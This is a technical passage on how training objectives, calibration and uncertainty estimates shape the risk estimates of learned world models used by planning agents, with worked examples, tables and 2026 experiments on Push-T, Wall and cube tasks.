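Normalizing the hinge-trained energies with β = 1 gives a 27% chance of a fall in all three rows. A different β would change that figure but keep it the same in every row, so rescaling the energies later can't recover the odds. Real networks don't reach the exact optimum, and their energy gaps may vary somewhat with the odds, but the objective doesn't make them do so.

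Like the hinge loss, the exponential loss, exp(E(correct answer) − E(best wrong answer)), belongs to LeCun and Huang's margin family and omits the normalizer Z. With two outcomes, the energy gap that minimizes the expected exponential loss is half the log-odds, so setting β = 2 recovers the probabilities exactly. The hinge loss's problem is therefore caused by its flat region, not the missing normalizer.

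LeCun and Huang chose these losses for tasks that only need the best answer. An earlier handwriting recognizer trained with a related loss went into commercial use. In LeCun and Huang's own experiment, a margin-type loss cut the error rate on photographs of toys from 6.8% to 6.3%. Each photograph had only one right label, so the experiment didn't test the loss on cases with several right answers.

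The average squared error, |prediction − y|², is lowest when the prediction is the conditional mean of y, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Suppose the cup has a 4% chance of falling when pushed, and let y be its height after the push, which is 0 if it stays on the table and −75 centimetres if it falls. The best prediction is −3 centimetres, although the cup never ends up at that height. Setting the cup down gently on a shelf 3 centimetres below the table top gives the same prediction without any risk. Squared error is therefore a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. *Prediction scores*, a set of notes for the statistics package inlabru, describes such rules as sensitive only to a summary such as the mean.

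What a model learns from squared error depends on what it has to predict. If y is 1 when a cup falls and 0 when it stays, the mean of y is the probability of a fall, and a model trained with squared error learns to predict that mean. A designer who knows which accidents matter can therefore train a small extra predictor for each one with ordinary regression. A plain JEPA predicts a representation of the whole scene, so with squared error it learns the mean of the representations that might follow.

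### The blind spot of score matching

Score matching is strictly proper, but it can get the probability of a disaster almost arbitrarily wrong. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) pointed out that if the data fall into two groups with nothing in between, the slopes of the log-density within each group carry no information about the groups' relative sizes. Wenliang and Kanagawa analyzed this problem for pairs of bell curves in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* (2020).

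Let ordinary outcomes form a bell curve with variance 1 around −10 and disasters another around +10, with weight w on the disasters. Wenliang and Kanagawa's formula for the slope of the log-density then becomes

slope(y) = −(y + 10) + 20 r(y), with r(y) = w e²⁰ʸ / (1 − w + w e²⁰ʸ)

where r(y) is the share of the density at y that belongs to the disaster curve. To the left of zero r(y) is practically 0 and to the right it is practically 1, whatever the value of w.

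| Outcome y | Slope if disasters have weight 50% | Slope if disasters have weight 1% |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 |
| −8 | −2 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | −9.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Even at y = −7, three standard deviations from the centre of the ordinary outcomes, the two slopes differ by only about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰. They differ noticeably only in a narrow strip around zero, and with equal weights only about one outcome in 10²¹ lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

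With β = 1, the two energy hollows are equally deep if the weights are equal. If disasters have a weight of 1%, their hollow is shallower by ln 99 ≈ 4.6. To find this difference from slopes alone, one has to add up the slope from one hollow to the other. The entire 4.6 comes from the strip without data, where no observation corrects the slope the network produces.

When the data are split 50/50 and the model has a 99/1 split, the logarithmic score is 1.6 worse than its best possible value, but the Fisher divergence is only about 5 × 10⁻²¹. Strict propriety guarantees that a wrong forecast has a worse expected grade, but not that the difference is large enough to detect with a finite amount of data.

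In Wenliang and Kanagawa's examples, the Fisher divergence between an even mixture and one with weights of 0.1% and 99.9% was only 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. For data from a single bell curve, a model with half its weight on a second, non-existent one had a divergence of only 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. A model trained to minimize this divergence may therefore miss a real danger or invent one. For example, an agent should refuse a gamble that gains 1 or loses 100 if the loss has a 5% chance, since the expected value is −4.05. If its model gives the loss a 0.1% chance, the agent expects to gain 0.90 and accepts.

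The same thing happens with discrete outcomes. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) tested a discrete version of the Fisher divergence on mixtures of two Poisson distributions, which describe counts. The divergence identified the right proportions when the two distributions overlapped, but barely changed with the proportions when the distributions were far apart. *When Scores Learn Geometry* shows more generally that, at low noise levels σ, slopes carry stronger information about where the data lie than about how they are distributed there, by a factor that grows as 1/σ². This might be enough for a planner that only considers which outcomes are possible, but it would not be enough for one that weighs risks.

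Wenliang and Kanagawa say that such a model may still be suitable for local tasks like removing noise from an image. The blind spot also disappears if enough data connect the groups. Accidents often lack such data; for example, a cup ends up on the table or on the floor, and hardly ever in between.

### Noise as a remedy

As a simple workaround, the 2018 paper suggested sorting the data into clusters, fitting a model to each one, and weighting each model by the number of data points in its cluster. The counts give the clusters' relative probabilities, which the slopes alone don't. This works if the clusters are easy to find, which may not be true for video.

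A more general remedy is to add noise to the data until the groups overlap. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives each bell curve in the example a variance of 101. This puts 24% of outcomes between −5 and 5, where the slopes for the two weightings clearly differ. At zero they are 0 and −0.097, and typical slopes in the distribution are around 0.1. The noise leaves the weights unchanged. Raising the temperature also broadens the curves, but it changes the weights. At β = ½, each weight is replaced by its square root and the results are normalized, so weights of 99% and 1% on two well-separated curves become roughly 91% and 9%.

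Denoising score matching trains directly on blurred data. It adds noise of standard deviation γ to a recorded outcome y to get a noisy outcome ỹ, then trains the network's slope at ỹ to match (y − ỹ)/γ², which points back to the clean outcome. Many clean outcomes could have produced the same ỹ, so the targets vary, and squared error makes the network learn their mean. Learning only the mean is an advantage here, because that mean is exactly the slope of the blurred data's log-density. Diffusion models repeat this training at many noise levels. To generate a sample, they start from pure noise and follow the learned slopes as the noise level decreases.

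This explains a puzzle about image generators, which often produce the different types of image in sensible proportions although slopes at low noise are almost unaffected by those proportions. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, show that the intermediate noise levels supply the missing information. Under their assumptions, the best estimate of the weights from noise-free slopes alone has a worst-case squared error at least twice that of the best estimate from slopes at a suitable noise level. They also define a sensitivity index, for which

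(error in the weight)² ≤ training loss / sensitivity index

where the training loss counts only the error in the slopes. With a loss of 0.0001 and an index of 1, the weight is off by at most one percentage point. With an index of 0.01, the bound rises to ten points. The index depends on how training divides its effort among noise levels, and the paper finds that a poor choice can exaggerate some groups at the expense of others. Even the better of these two bounds is loose for rare disasters, since an error of one point could double a 1% risk or remove it altogether.

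Dennehy and colleagues' result is about samples and does not carry over to energies. OuYang and colleagues trained a separate energy function for each noise level with denoising score matching, and the energies still did not reflect the groups' weights. The two findings are compatible. A sampler passes through the high noise levels, where the groups overlap, and has largely settled on a group by the time it reaches the low ones. But training fits the lowest-level energy only to the slopes at that level, and nothing ties the depths of its minima to what the model learned at the higher levels. A planner that compares energies therefore can't rely on the good record of diffusion samplers.

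OuYang and colleagues add a classification task to supply the missing tie. The model is given a blurred outcome and predicts which of several noise levels it came from, using only the energies at those levels and a trainable constant for each. The classifier depends on the energies themselves, not their slopes, so its predictions change with the weights. The task is not sufficient alone, because multiplying the densities at all levels by the same function of y leaves the classifier unchanged. Combined with denoising score matching, it has the true densities as its only optimum. With two noise levels, the task adds one network evaluation per training example.

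The paper tests this on mixtures of 40 bell curves in up to 128 dimensions. In 128 dimensions, the energies trained by denoising alone had a classification loss of 384, against 4.4 with the added task, while sample quality was similar or slightly worse. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, since the new method trains on that loss. A more independent test was to compute a known free-energy difference for a small molecule, alanine dipeptide. The reference value is 29.43. An existing method gave 27.30, and adding the classification task brought it to 29.02. The paper describes its experiments as limited in scale and leaves images to future work. It also shows that the choice of levels matters, because the task becomes insensitive to the weights again as two levels move very close together.

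The remedy is a relative of noise-contrastive estimation in which one noise level serves as the noise for another. Ordinary noise-contrastive estimation also avoids the blind spot if the noise reaches the disasters. In the two-curve example, the noise could be a broad bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10, with one noise sample per real one. Then 14% of the samples at +10 are real when disasters have a weight of 1%, and 89% are real when they have a weight of 50%, a difference the classifier can easily detect. If the noise stays close to −10, practically every sample at +10 is real in both cases, so the comparison doesn't reveal the disasters' weight. Choosing the noise therefore requires knowing roughly where the disasters are.

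The theory has a similar gap. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) notes that at any fixed noise level, the problem can return as the groups move further apart. It also notes that earlier guarantees did not cover the case where both the positions and the weights of the groups are unknown. An agent faces this case when it has to learn both what can go wrong and how often.

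### What each objective determines

The entries in the table hold for a flexible network trained to the optimum on unlimited data. One has to measure a real model's calibration to know how close it comes to this ideal. The last column is about comparing the energies of one outcome, such as the goal, under different actions.

| Objective | Best answer | Ranking of outcomes | Energy differences within an action | Comparison across actions |
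|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | Yes, if it has more than half the probability | No | No | No |
| Squared error | Only the mean | No | Only if outcomes are Gaussian with the assumed spread | Only under the same condition |
| Logarithmic score | Yes | Yes | Yes | After adding ln Z |
| Score matching without noise | Only within a group of connected outcomes | Only within a group | Only within a group | No, because Z inherits the wrong weights |
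| Denoising score matching plus noise-level classification | Yes | Yes | Yes | After adding ln Z |
| Real-or-noise classification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the network can absorb ln Z(x, a) |
| Ranking against noise (InfoNCE), with the noise density put back | Yes | Yes | Yes | After removing the offset c(x, a) |

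## Calibration, and how a planner's search undoes it

To find out how good a model's probabilities are, one has to compare them with what happens. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, explain the test with weather forecasts: of all the days with a forecast 60% chance of rain, 60% should turn out rainy. In symbols, if p(X) is the forecast for case X, and Y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the forecaster is calibrated if

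P(Y = 1 | p(X) = q) = q

for every probability q that the forecaster uses.

### Calibration, sharpness and ranking

Suppose a robot pushes a cup on a table, starting half of its pushes in the middle and half near the edge, and a model forecasts whether the cup will stay on.

| Start of the push | Forecast that the cup stays | How often it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 99% | 70% |
| Near the edge | 60% | 30% |

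The model ranks the two kinds of push perfectly, but its predicted probabilities of success are far too high. The forecasts are good enough for a robot that only has to choose the safer push, but a robot that must keep breakages below 5% would go ahead with pushes that fail 30% of the time.

A forecaster that gives every push a 50% chance of keeping the cup on the table is perfectly calibrated here, since half the cups stay on, but its forecasts are useless for choosing between pushes. It lacks sharpness, which is how close forecasts come to 0% or 100%. Sharpness doesn't depend on outcomes, so a 99% forecast is sharp even when it is wrong. The best forecaster that knows only where the push starts gives some pushes 70% and others 30%.

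A proper scoring rule grades these qualities together. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Its average splits into three parts:

average score = average of (p − f_p)² − average of (f_p − f)² + f(1 − f)

Here f_p is how often the event happens when the forecast is p, and f is how often it happens overall. The first term measures miscalibration. The second is the resolution, which is large when the event's frequency varies widely between forecasts. The last depends only on the events.

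| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 60% | 0.087 | 0.040 | 0.297 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 |

The model that ranks the pushes perfectly scores worse than the one that doesn't distinguish between them. Other proper scores split in the same way but measure the gaps differently. The logarithmic score, for instance, penalizes a forecast of 99% that should have been 70% much more heavily.

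### Measuring the error

The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. One sorts the forecasts into bins, say ten of equal width, and finds the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. For the 99% and 60% forecasts, it is 0.295.

A low calibration error can be misleading because errors cancel within a bin. Suppose half the forecasts between 0% and 10% are 1% and the other half are 9%, but accidents follow the 1% forecasts 9% of the time and the 9% forecasts 1% of the time. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 5%, so the bin's error is zero. An agent that accepts only risks below 2% would then accept all the dangerous cases and refuse all the safe ones. Narrower bins would reveal this, but they hold fewer cases, so chance alone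 makes even a perfect forecaster look miscalibrated. Rare errors also have little effect, since a forecast that is wrong by 90 percentage points in one case out of a thousand adds at most 0.0009.

Hu and Wu prefer to measure how much miscalibration reduces the payoff from decisions. In their example, half the forecasts are 40% and half are 60%, while the true frequencies are 20% and 80% respectively. Suppose a robot gains 3 from a successful grasp and loses 7 from a failed one, so it should grasp only when the chance of success is above 70%. If it takes the forecasts at face value, it never grasps. If it treated the 60% forecasts as 80%, it would grasp half the time and gain 1 per grasp on average, so miscalibration lowers its average payoff by 0.5 per case. The calibration decision loss is the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. As *Testable and Actionable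 Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains, forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when this loss is zero for every decision.

The first term of the Brier split, miscalibration, is a loss of the same kind. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) describes a one-to-one match between bounded proper scores and decisions with bounded payoffs, so each score's miscalibration term measures how much someone facing the matching decision loses by trusting the forecasts.

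### Recalibration needs something to count

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities after training, using held-out cases with known outcomes. Temperature scaling multiplies all the energies by a single number, the inverse temperature β, chosen to give the best logarithmic score on those cases. This sets the scale that energies lack. Guo and colleagues popularized the method in 2017 with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which found that the deep image classifiers of the time were overconfident and that temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error.

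No single β corrects the forecasts for both groups of pushes. For pushes from the middle of the table, β = 0.18 lowers the forecast from 99% to the correct 70%. For pushes near the edge, the forecast has to drop from 60% to 30%, but with two outcomes no positive β can move a probability across 50%. The best compromise is about β = 0.16, which gives 68% for the middle and 52% near the edge.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the held-out cases by score and fits the step function that best follows the observed frequencies without decreasing. If three groups of equal size have frequencies of 10%, 30% and 20% in order of rising score, the last two are out of order, so the method merges them and returns 10%, 25% and 25%. For the cups, it returns the correct 70% and 30%. This flexibility requires more data, especially for rare accidents. If the top step contains 50 pushes and no falls,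 the method estimates the risk at 0%, although a true risk of 5% would produce 50 safe pushes about one time in 13.

Neither method can add resolution, so isotonic regression can't recover the odds that a hinge loss has lost any more than rescaling can.

Both methods also count how often an event followed a given score. For an image classifier, the event is that the label was right. A self-supervised world model learns from unlabelled video, and its outcome is a list of numbers that will never recur exactly, so there is nothing to count until someone names an event, such as the cup being on the floor, and finds a way to detect it. Conformal prediction, which sets error-controlled thresholds from held-out cases, has a similar requirement. Detection is usually left to the user. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) checked 163 papers that built world models and found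 only 6 with an interface for querying the states of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. Only five of the 163 models were joint-embedding predictors (JEPAs), so this is mostly evidence about other designs, but a JEPA doesn't even produce a picture that a person could inspect. Training a small extra predictor for each accident also requires labelled events.

### Asking only for the right losses

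Full calibration is impractical when there are many outcomes. It would require collecting cases in which the model gave the same probability to each outcome in turn, and then checking all the frequencies. Zhao and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, decision calibration, in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). It requires that a decision maker can use the forecasts to calculate the expected loss of a decision rule correctly:

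E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p(X)))]

The rule δ chooses an action based on the forecast p(X), and ℓ is the loss. Ŷ on the left is an outcome drawn from the forecast, and Y on the right is the actual outcome. The equation must hold for every loss and every rule in a chosen set.

Whether a forecast is accurate enough depends on the losses attached to the outcomes. Suppose a model predicts that a pushed cup has an 11% chance of tipping over and a 4% chance of falling off, when the true chances are 4% and 11%. If each accident has a loss of 1, the expected loss of pushing is 0.15 with either set of numbers, so the error doesn't matter. If a fall has a loss of 10 instead, the expected loss is 0.51 using the model's numbers but 1.14 using the true ones.

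Decision calibration seems well suited to an agent with a short list of accidents to avoid, but its computational and statistical benefits are limited. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that for yes-or-no events, decision calibration for simple misclassification costs is equivalent to ordinary calibration, so it has no such benefits there. With richer outcomes, non-linear losses effectively cancel the benefits, according to *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025). Losses from accidents are often non-linear. For example, moving a cup two centimetres can take it over the edge of a table and break it.

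Zhao and colleagues also warn that the condition concerns the average loss over randomly drawn cases and guarantees nothing about an individual decision. This is a serious limitation for a planner, because it carries out the best-scoring of thousands of plans, and a plan can score best either because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 100 plans are all worth exactly 0, and a model estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are unbiased, but the highest of the 100 is about 2.5 on average, so a planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by that much on average. The average overestimate is 0.85 with 3 plans and 1.54 with 10. With 9,000, the number of candidates a planner may score for one Push-T plan, it would be about 3.8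 if the errors were independent.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives their proof that it occurs whenever the estimates are unbiased. Let A be the plan with the highest estimate and B the plan with the highest true value. A plan's overestimate is its estimate minus its true value. A's estimate is at least B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B is picked by true value and its estimate is unbiased, so its overestimate is zero on average, and A's can't be negative on average.

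The curse weakens when plans share errors. If the model is too optimistic about all plans by the same amount, choosing between them adds no further bias. Candidates late in a planner's search resemble one another and probably share much of their error, so 3.8 is too high for a real planner. The curse also weakens when the plans' true values differ, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, they first put the expected disappointment at 0.22, and their 2007 correction raised it to 0.54. In that case, the planner still overestimates the value of its choice on average, even though it picks the best option 73% of the time.

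Unbiased estimates can be badly calibrated. An estimate is unbiased if, for a plan with a given true value, the errors average to zero. It is calibrated if, among plans with a given estimate, the true values average to that estimate. The estimates in the example are unbiased, but they are badly calibrated because plans with an estimate of 2.5 are worth 0. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length, is to combine each estimate with a prior distribution over true values and use the result to choose a plan.

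With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate with error variance s² shrinks to 1/(1 + s²) of its size. An estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks to 1.6, while an estimate of 2.5 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.5, so the planner switches to the plan with the lower original estimate. If all the estimates have the same error variance, the order of the plans stays the same, but the correction can still matter to a cautious agent because the best plan may no longer look better than doing nothing. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions should come from. This is hard to answer for a learned world model, because the size of the error depends on how far a plan strays from the training data, and the model would have to be well calibrated about that too.

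A model can be well calibrated on recorded data and still be wrong about the plans a planner chooses. Suppose a model gave 10,000 recorded pushes a 99% chance of success. Of these, 9,900 were ordinary pushes that all succeeded, and 100 were odd, violent pushes that all failed, so the 99% forecast is perfectly calibrated on this record. If a planner then searches for a 99% plan in a situation where no ordinary push scores that high, it will find only violent pushes, all of which fail.

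*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that a similar failure can occur with a model that is accurate on average. In its example, historical data cover treatments evenly between 0 and 1, and the best treatment is at t₀. A simple model of the wrong shape, fitted by least squares, puts the best treatment at 1. If t₀ is 0.9, the model predicts that this treatment will achieve 95% of the best achievable outcome, but the actual outcome is zero. Shrinking noisy estimates wouldn't address this error, because it comes from the model's shape.

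A guarantee would need a bound on the model's error for every available plan. If no estimate is off by more than ε, and the search finds a plan whose estimate is within δ of the highest, that plan's true value is at most 2ε + δ below the best plan's. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), which derives this bound for organizational planning, points out that better search reduces only δ, and that ε can't be obtained from an average validation error.

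### Low prediction error, poor plans

Experiments on latent world models in 2026 support this. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) traced a cross-entropy search using LeWorldModel on one Push-T problem. The search reduced the latent distance, the planner's only measure of a plan, to 4.40, compared with 4.75 for an expert's actions. Meanwhile, the plan moved steadily away from the expert's, and its largest action grew to 2.3 times the expert's largest. A single trace shows that this can happen, but not how often, and a plan that differs from the expert's may still work.

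Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AD-WM*, examined why prediction error is a poor guide to planning performance. Little changes between one frame and the next, so a predictor that ignores the action and forecasts no change has a small error, even though it gives every plan the same latent distance and so cannot help choose between them. They trained five variants of a model to move a cube with a simulated robot arm, and tested them from hard starting positions in which the gripper was not yet touching the cube. The LeWorldModel baseline had the lowest one-step prediction error (0.0027) and succeeded in 3.7% of trials. Their model, AD-WM, had the highest error (0.0043) and succeeded in 52.0%. The two errors are not strictly comparable, because each model measures error in its own representation, but nobody could have used them to pick the better planner.

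Ranking all candidates well didn't predict success either. Qiu and colleagues gave each model the same 300 candidate plans per case and ran all of them in the simulator. Ranking accuracy across all 300 plans had a correlation of −0.40 with success. They then took the 30 plans each model rated best and measured how far the best of those fell short of the best of all 300. Models with a smaller shortfall were more successful, with a correlation of 0.86. These figures come from 15 trained models on one task, but they fit the theory, because a planner is exposed to errors only among the plans it keeps.

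*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates errors of prediction from errors of the planning cost. In its test, 300 candidate plans from the last round of LeWorldModel's search were each scored twice, first using the predicted ending and then using the representation of the actual ending. The two top-30 lists shared between 2.6 and 4.1 plans on average, depending on the task, when chance would give 3. The candidates may have been hard to tell apart because the search had already selected all 300. On Push-T, though, the correlation between latent distance and physical distance from the goal rose from 0.19 to 0.63 when actual endings replaced predicted ones. On the cube task it stayed near zero even with the actual endings, so latent distance was a bad measure of success there, and a perfect predictor wouldn't have helped.

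### When longer search makes plans worse

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) provides the clearest measurements. The title refers to images optimized until a classifier confidently mislabels them. Researchers normally grade a planner on the last plan of a search, or on a whole episode with replanning. Tian and colleagues instead ran the plan from every round of the search in the simulator, always from the same starting state, to see whether the search found good plans and then discarded them.

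On a task called Wall, the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner used DINO-WM, a latent world model built on a frozen image encoder. After 11 rounds of search, 56% of the plans reached the goal, compared with 39% after the standard 30 rounds and 28% after 60. Yet the model's predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard search. At round 10, the true difference in cost between two candidate plans was, on average, 85% of the predicted difference. By round 20 it was 44%, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's mistakes.

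Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. All three Push-T combinations were among those six, which agrees with *Search or Scoring?*, which found that most remaining failures on Push-T came from weak search. Whether more search helps or hurts therefore depends on the task and the model, so a benefit on one benchmark is not evidence that more search is safe elsewhere.

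The Wall results stem from an error in the released training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the video frames but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the search found oversized actions that exploited the error. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. The most dramatic figures thus reflect a fault in one dataset, but the model's validation loss had been normal, so the usual check missed it. On the cube task, where only 3% of the planned actions left the range of the training data, the search still lost 16% of the problems it had solved.

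Some failures blamed on the model come from how the planner scores its plans. Vesessook and Yang point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that many planners score the end of a long plan but carry out only its beginning before replanning. Scoring the part the agent would carry out repaired performance on Push-T and a two-room navigation task.

### Repairs

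The obvious fix is to detect bad plans before running them. Tian and colleagues tried this on problems the search had solved at some point, comparing later plans that still worked with later ones that failed. On their measure, a perfect detector would score 1 and random guessing 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task. Several tests for unfamiliar predictions scored at most 0.63, because the search had selected plans whose predicted endings looked like ordinary frames from the training data. Limiting actions to the range of the training data helped on Wall but lowered success on the other two tasks where Tian and colleagues tried it.

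Their own repair checks whether a plan's actions match the model's predictions. A small network takes two consecutive predicted representations and estimates the action that would lead from the first to the second. If the estimate differs from the planned action, the plan is penalized. Each step of these models covers five elementary actions, and many combinations of five lead to the same place, so the network estimates only their sum. The penalty only has to be larger for bad plans than for good plans on the same problem, by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference, so it doesn't have to identify bad plans in general.

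| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost by the final plan | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 8% | 82% | 81% |
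| JEPA-WM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 6% | 67% | 52% |

JEPA-WM is a third released world model, MPPI is another planner that samples action sequences, and Reacher is a task with a jointed arm. The check did better on Wall than stopping the search at its best round (56%) or penalizing disagreement among five predictors (61%). It didn't help planners that rarely lost a solved problem, and it seems to have harmed some of them, so it makes sense to run the test before using the check.

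Pham and Bera's method, LEAP, adds a second check on whether a plan reaches the goal. A small decoder, trained on 9,000 labelled examples, turns a predicted representation into physical quantities such as positions, and a plan has to match the goal in these quantities as well as in latent distance. Across four tasks, success rose from 77.5% with the cross-entropy method to 94.8%. Most of the gain came from starting with a plan proposed by a network trained on expert actions and improving it by following gradients. In a 50-trial comparison, these changes with latent distance alone reached 91.0% success, against 77.0% for the cross-entropy method and 96.5% when the decoder was added. The decoder also uses the same predicted representation as the latent distance, so if the predictor wrongly places a cup on the table, the decoded position will be wrong too.

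AD-WM changes the model but not the planner. Its predictor outputs the change from one representation to the next, and extra training terms make the action recoverable from the prediction. Without those terms, predicting changes still raised success on the hard cube starts from 3.7% to 34.7%. On a real robot arm, AD-WM completed 32 of 45 basic pick-and-place trials, compared with 19 of 45 for a model based on *V-JEPA 2*, though the trials were not in random order. On Push-T, it did slightly worse than the baseline, with 92% against 94%.

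Most systems already replan, and this repair works well where mistakes are reversible. On Wall, with each search limited to 10 rounds, the planner without the check reached 88% by its second plan, almost the same as with it. But replanning comes too late if the first plan does something irreversible, such as pushing a cup off a table.

One could also recalibrate on the planner's own final plans, by running them and counting how many succeed. This would remove the mismatch between recorded actions and selected ones, at least until someone changed the planner or the task. It would also require a simulator or a willingness to risk real accidents. On Wall it would achieve little, because the predicted cost barely separates good plans from bad ones. After recalibration, nearly every plan would get the same chance of success, and an agent with a fixed limit on risk would have to accept almost all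 of them or almost none.

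## Telling an unlikely outcome from an unfamiliar one

Even when recalibration makes 50% forecasts come true half the time, a 50% forecast can describe two different situations. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate them with a coin and a word. Someone who speaks no Swahili, asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail, would give each answer a 50% chance, just as they would if asked whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because more practice with it won't improve the forecast, while the uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would resolve it.

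### Two kinds of doubt, one number

Suppose a robot has pushed one cup from the same spot ten thousand times, and the cup fell half the time. The robot must now push a cup made of a material that never appeared in training. Its data can't rule out that such a cup always falls from that spot, or that it never does. An energy function can reasonably give "stays" and "falls" an energy of 1 each in both cases. Computing the normalizing constant Z doesn't distinguish the cases, because each outcome then gets a probability of 50% in both.

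The two cases look alike because a forecast made in ignorance is an average over hypotheses:

P(y | x, a) = Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(y | x, a)

Here Pₖ is the forecast under hypothesis k, and wₖ is how plausible that hypothesis is given the data. For the familiar cup, the chance of a fall is 50% under every plausible hypothesis. For the new cup, half the weight is on a hypothesis under which the chance is 100%, and half is on one under which it is 0%. The average is 50% for both cups, and no calculation can recover the hypotheses from the average alone.

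Researchers often express the difference with entropy, which is 0 for a certain outcome and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for an even chance:

entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the individual forecasts + disagreement

The average entropy on the right is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement is that of epistemic uncertainty. A single model gives only the total, which is 0.69 for both cups. That total is all average entropy for the familiar cup and all disagreement for the new one.

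Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to an agent that has to decide immediately. It does matter if the agent can wait, ask or run a test, or if it repeats the action. If a robot pushes ten cups, the expected number of falls is five whether the cups are familiar or made of the new material. However, the chance that all ten fall is about one in a thousand for the familiar cups and one in two for the new material.

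The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what information counts as obtainable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers state which resource would reduce the uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains after any amount of data from the system's normal conditions but disappears after one observation of a different kind. For example, if a robot has only slid cups of a new material gently, further gentle pushes won't reveal whether the material shatters, but dropping one cup will.

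Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the evidence has ruled out all but two hypotheses, which contradict each other. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) observes that epistemic uncertainty is then very high if one measures disagreement, but close to zero if one counts the remaining hypotheses. Measuring disagreement seems more useful for a planner, because the two hypotheses may require opposite actions.

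A better training objective probably can't teach a single network to tell an unlikely outcome from an unfamiliar one. Proper scoring rules reward a network for reporting honest probabilities, but no similar loss function seems to exist for epistemic uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) reached this conclusion in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, which studied networks that output a distribution over probability distributions.

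### High energy as an alarm

If training lowers the energy around the data and raises it elsewhere, unfamiliar things should have high energy, as do unlikely outcomes of familiar situations, such as a coin landing on its edge. Detecting unfamiliar situations, known in machine learning as out-of-distribution detection, therefore requires a score for the input x rather than for the outcome y.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, built such a score from an ordinary image classifier. The classifier computes a number fᵢ(x) for each label i, which one can read as a negative energy. The score is

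E(x) = −T ln Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

where T is a temperature, equal to 1/β. The sum is the classifier's normalizer, so here Z itself serves as the alarm. In one example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave its chosen label a probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. The energy scores, −11.2 and −7.1, were much further apart. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold on the classifier's confidence that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 51% of unfamiliar ones. With the energy score, that share fell to 33%.

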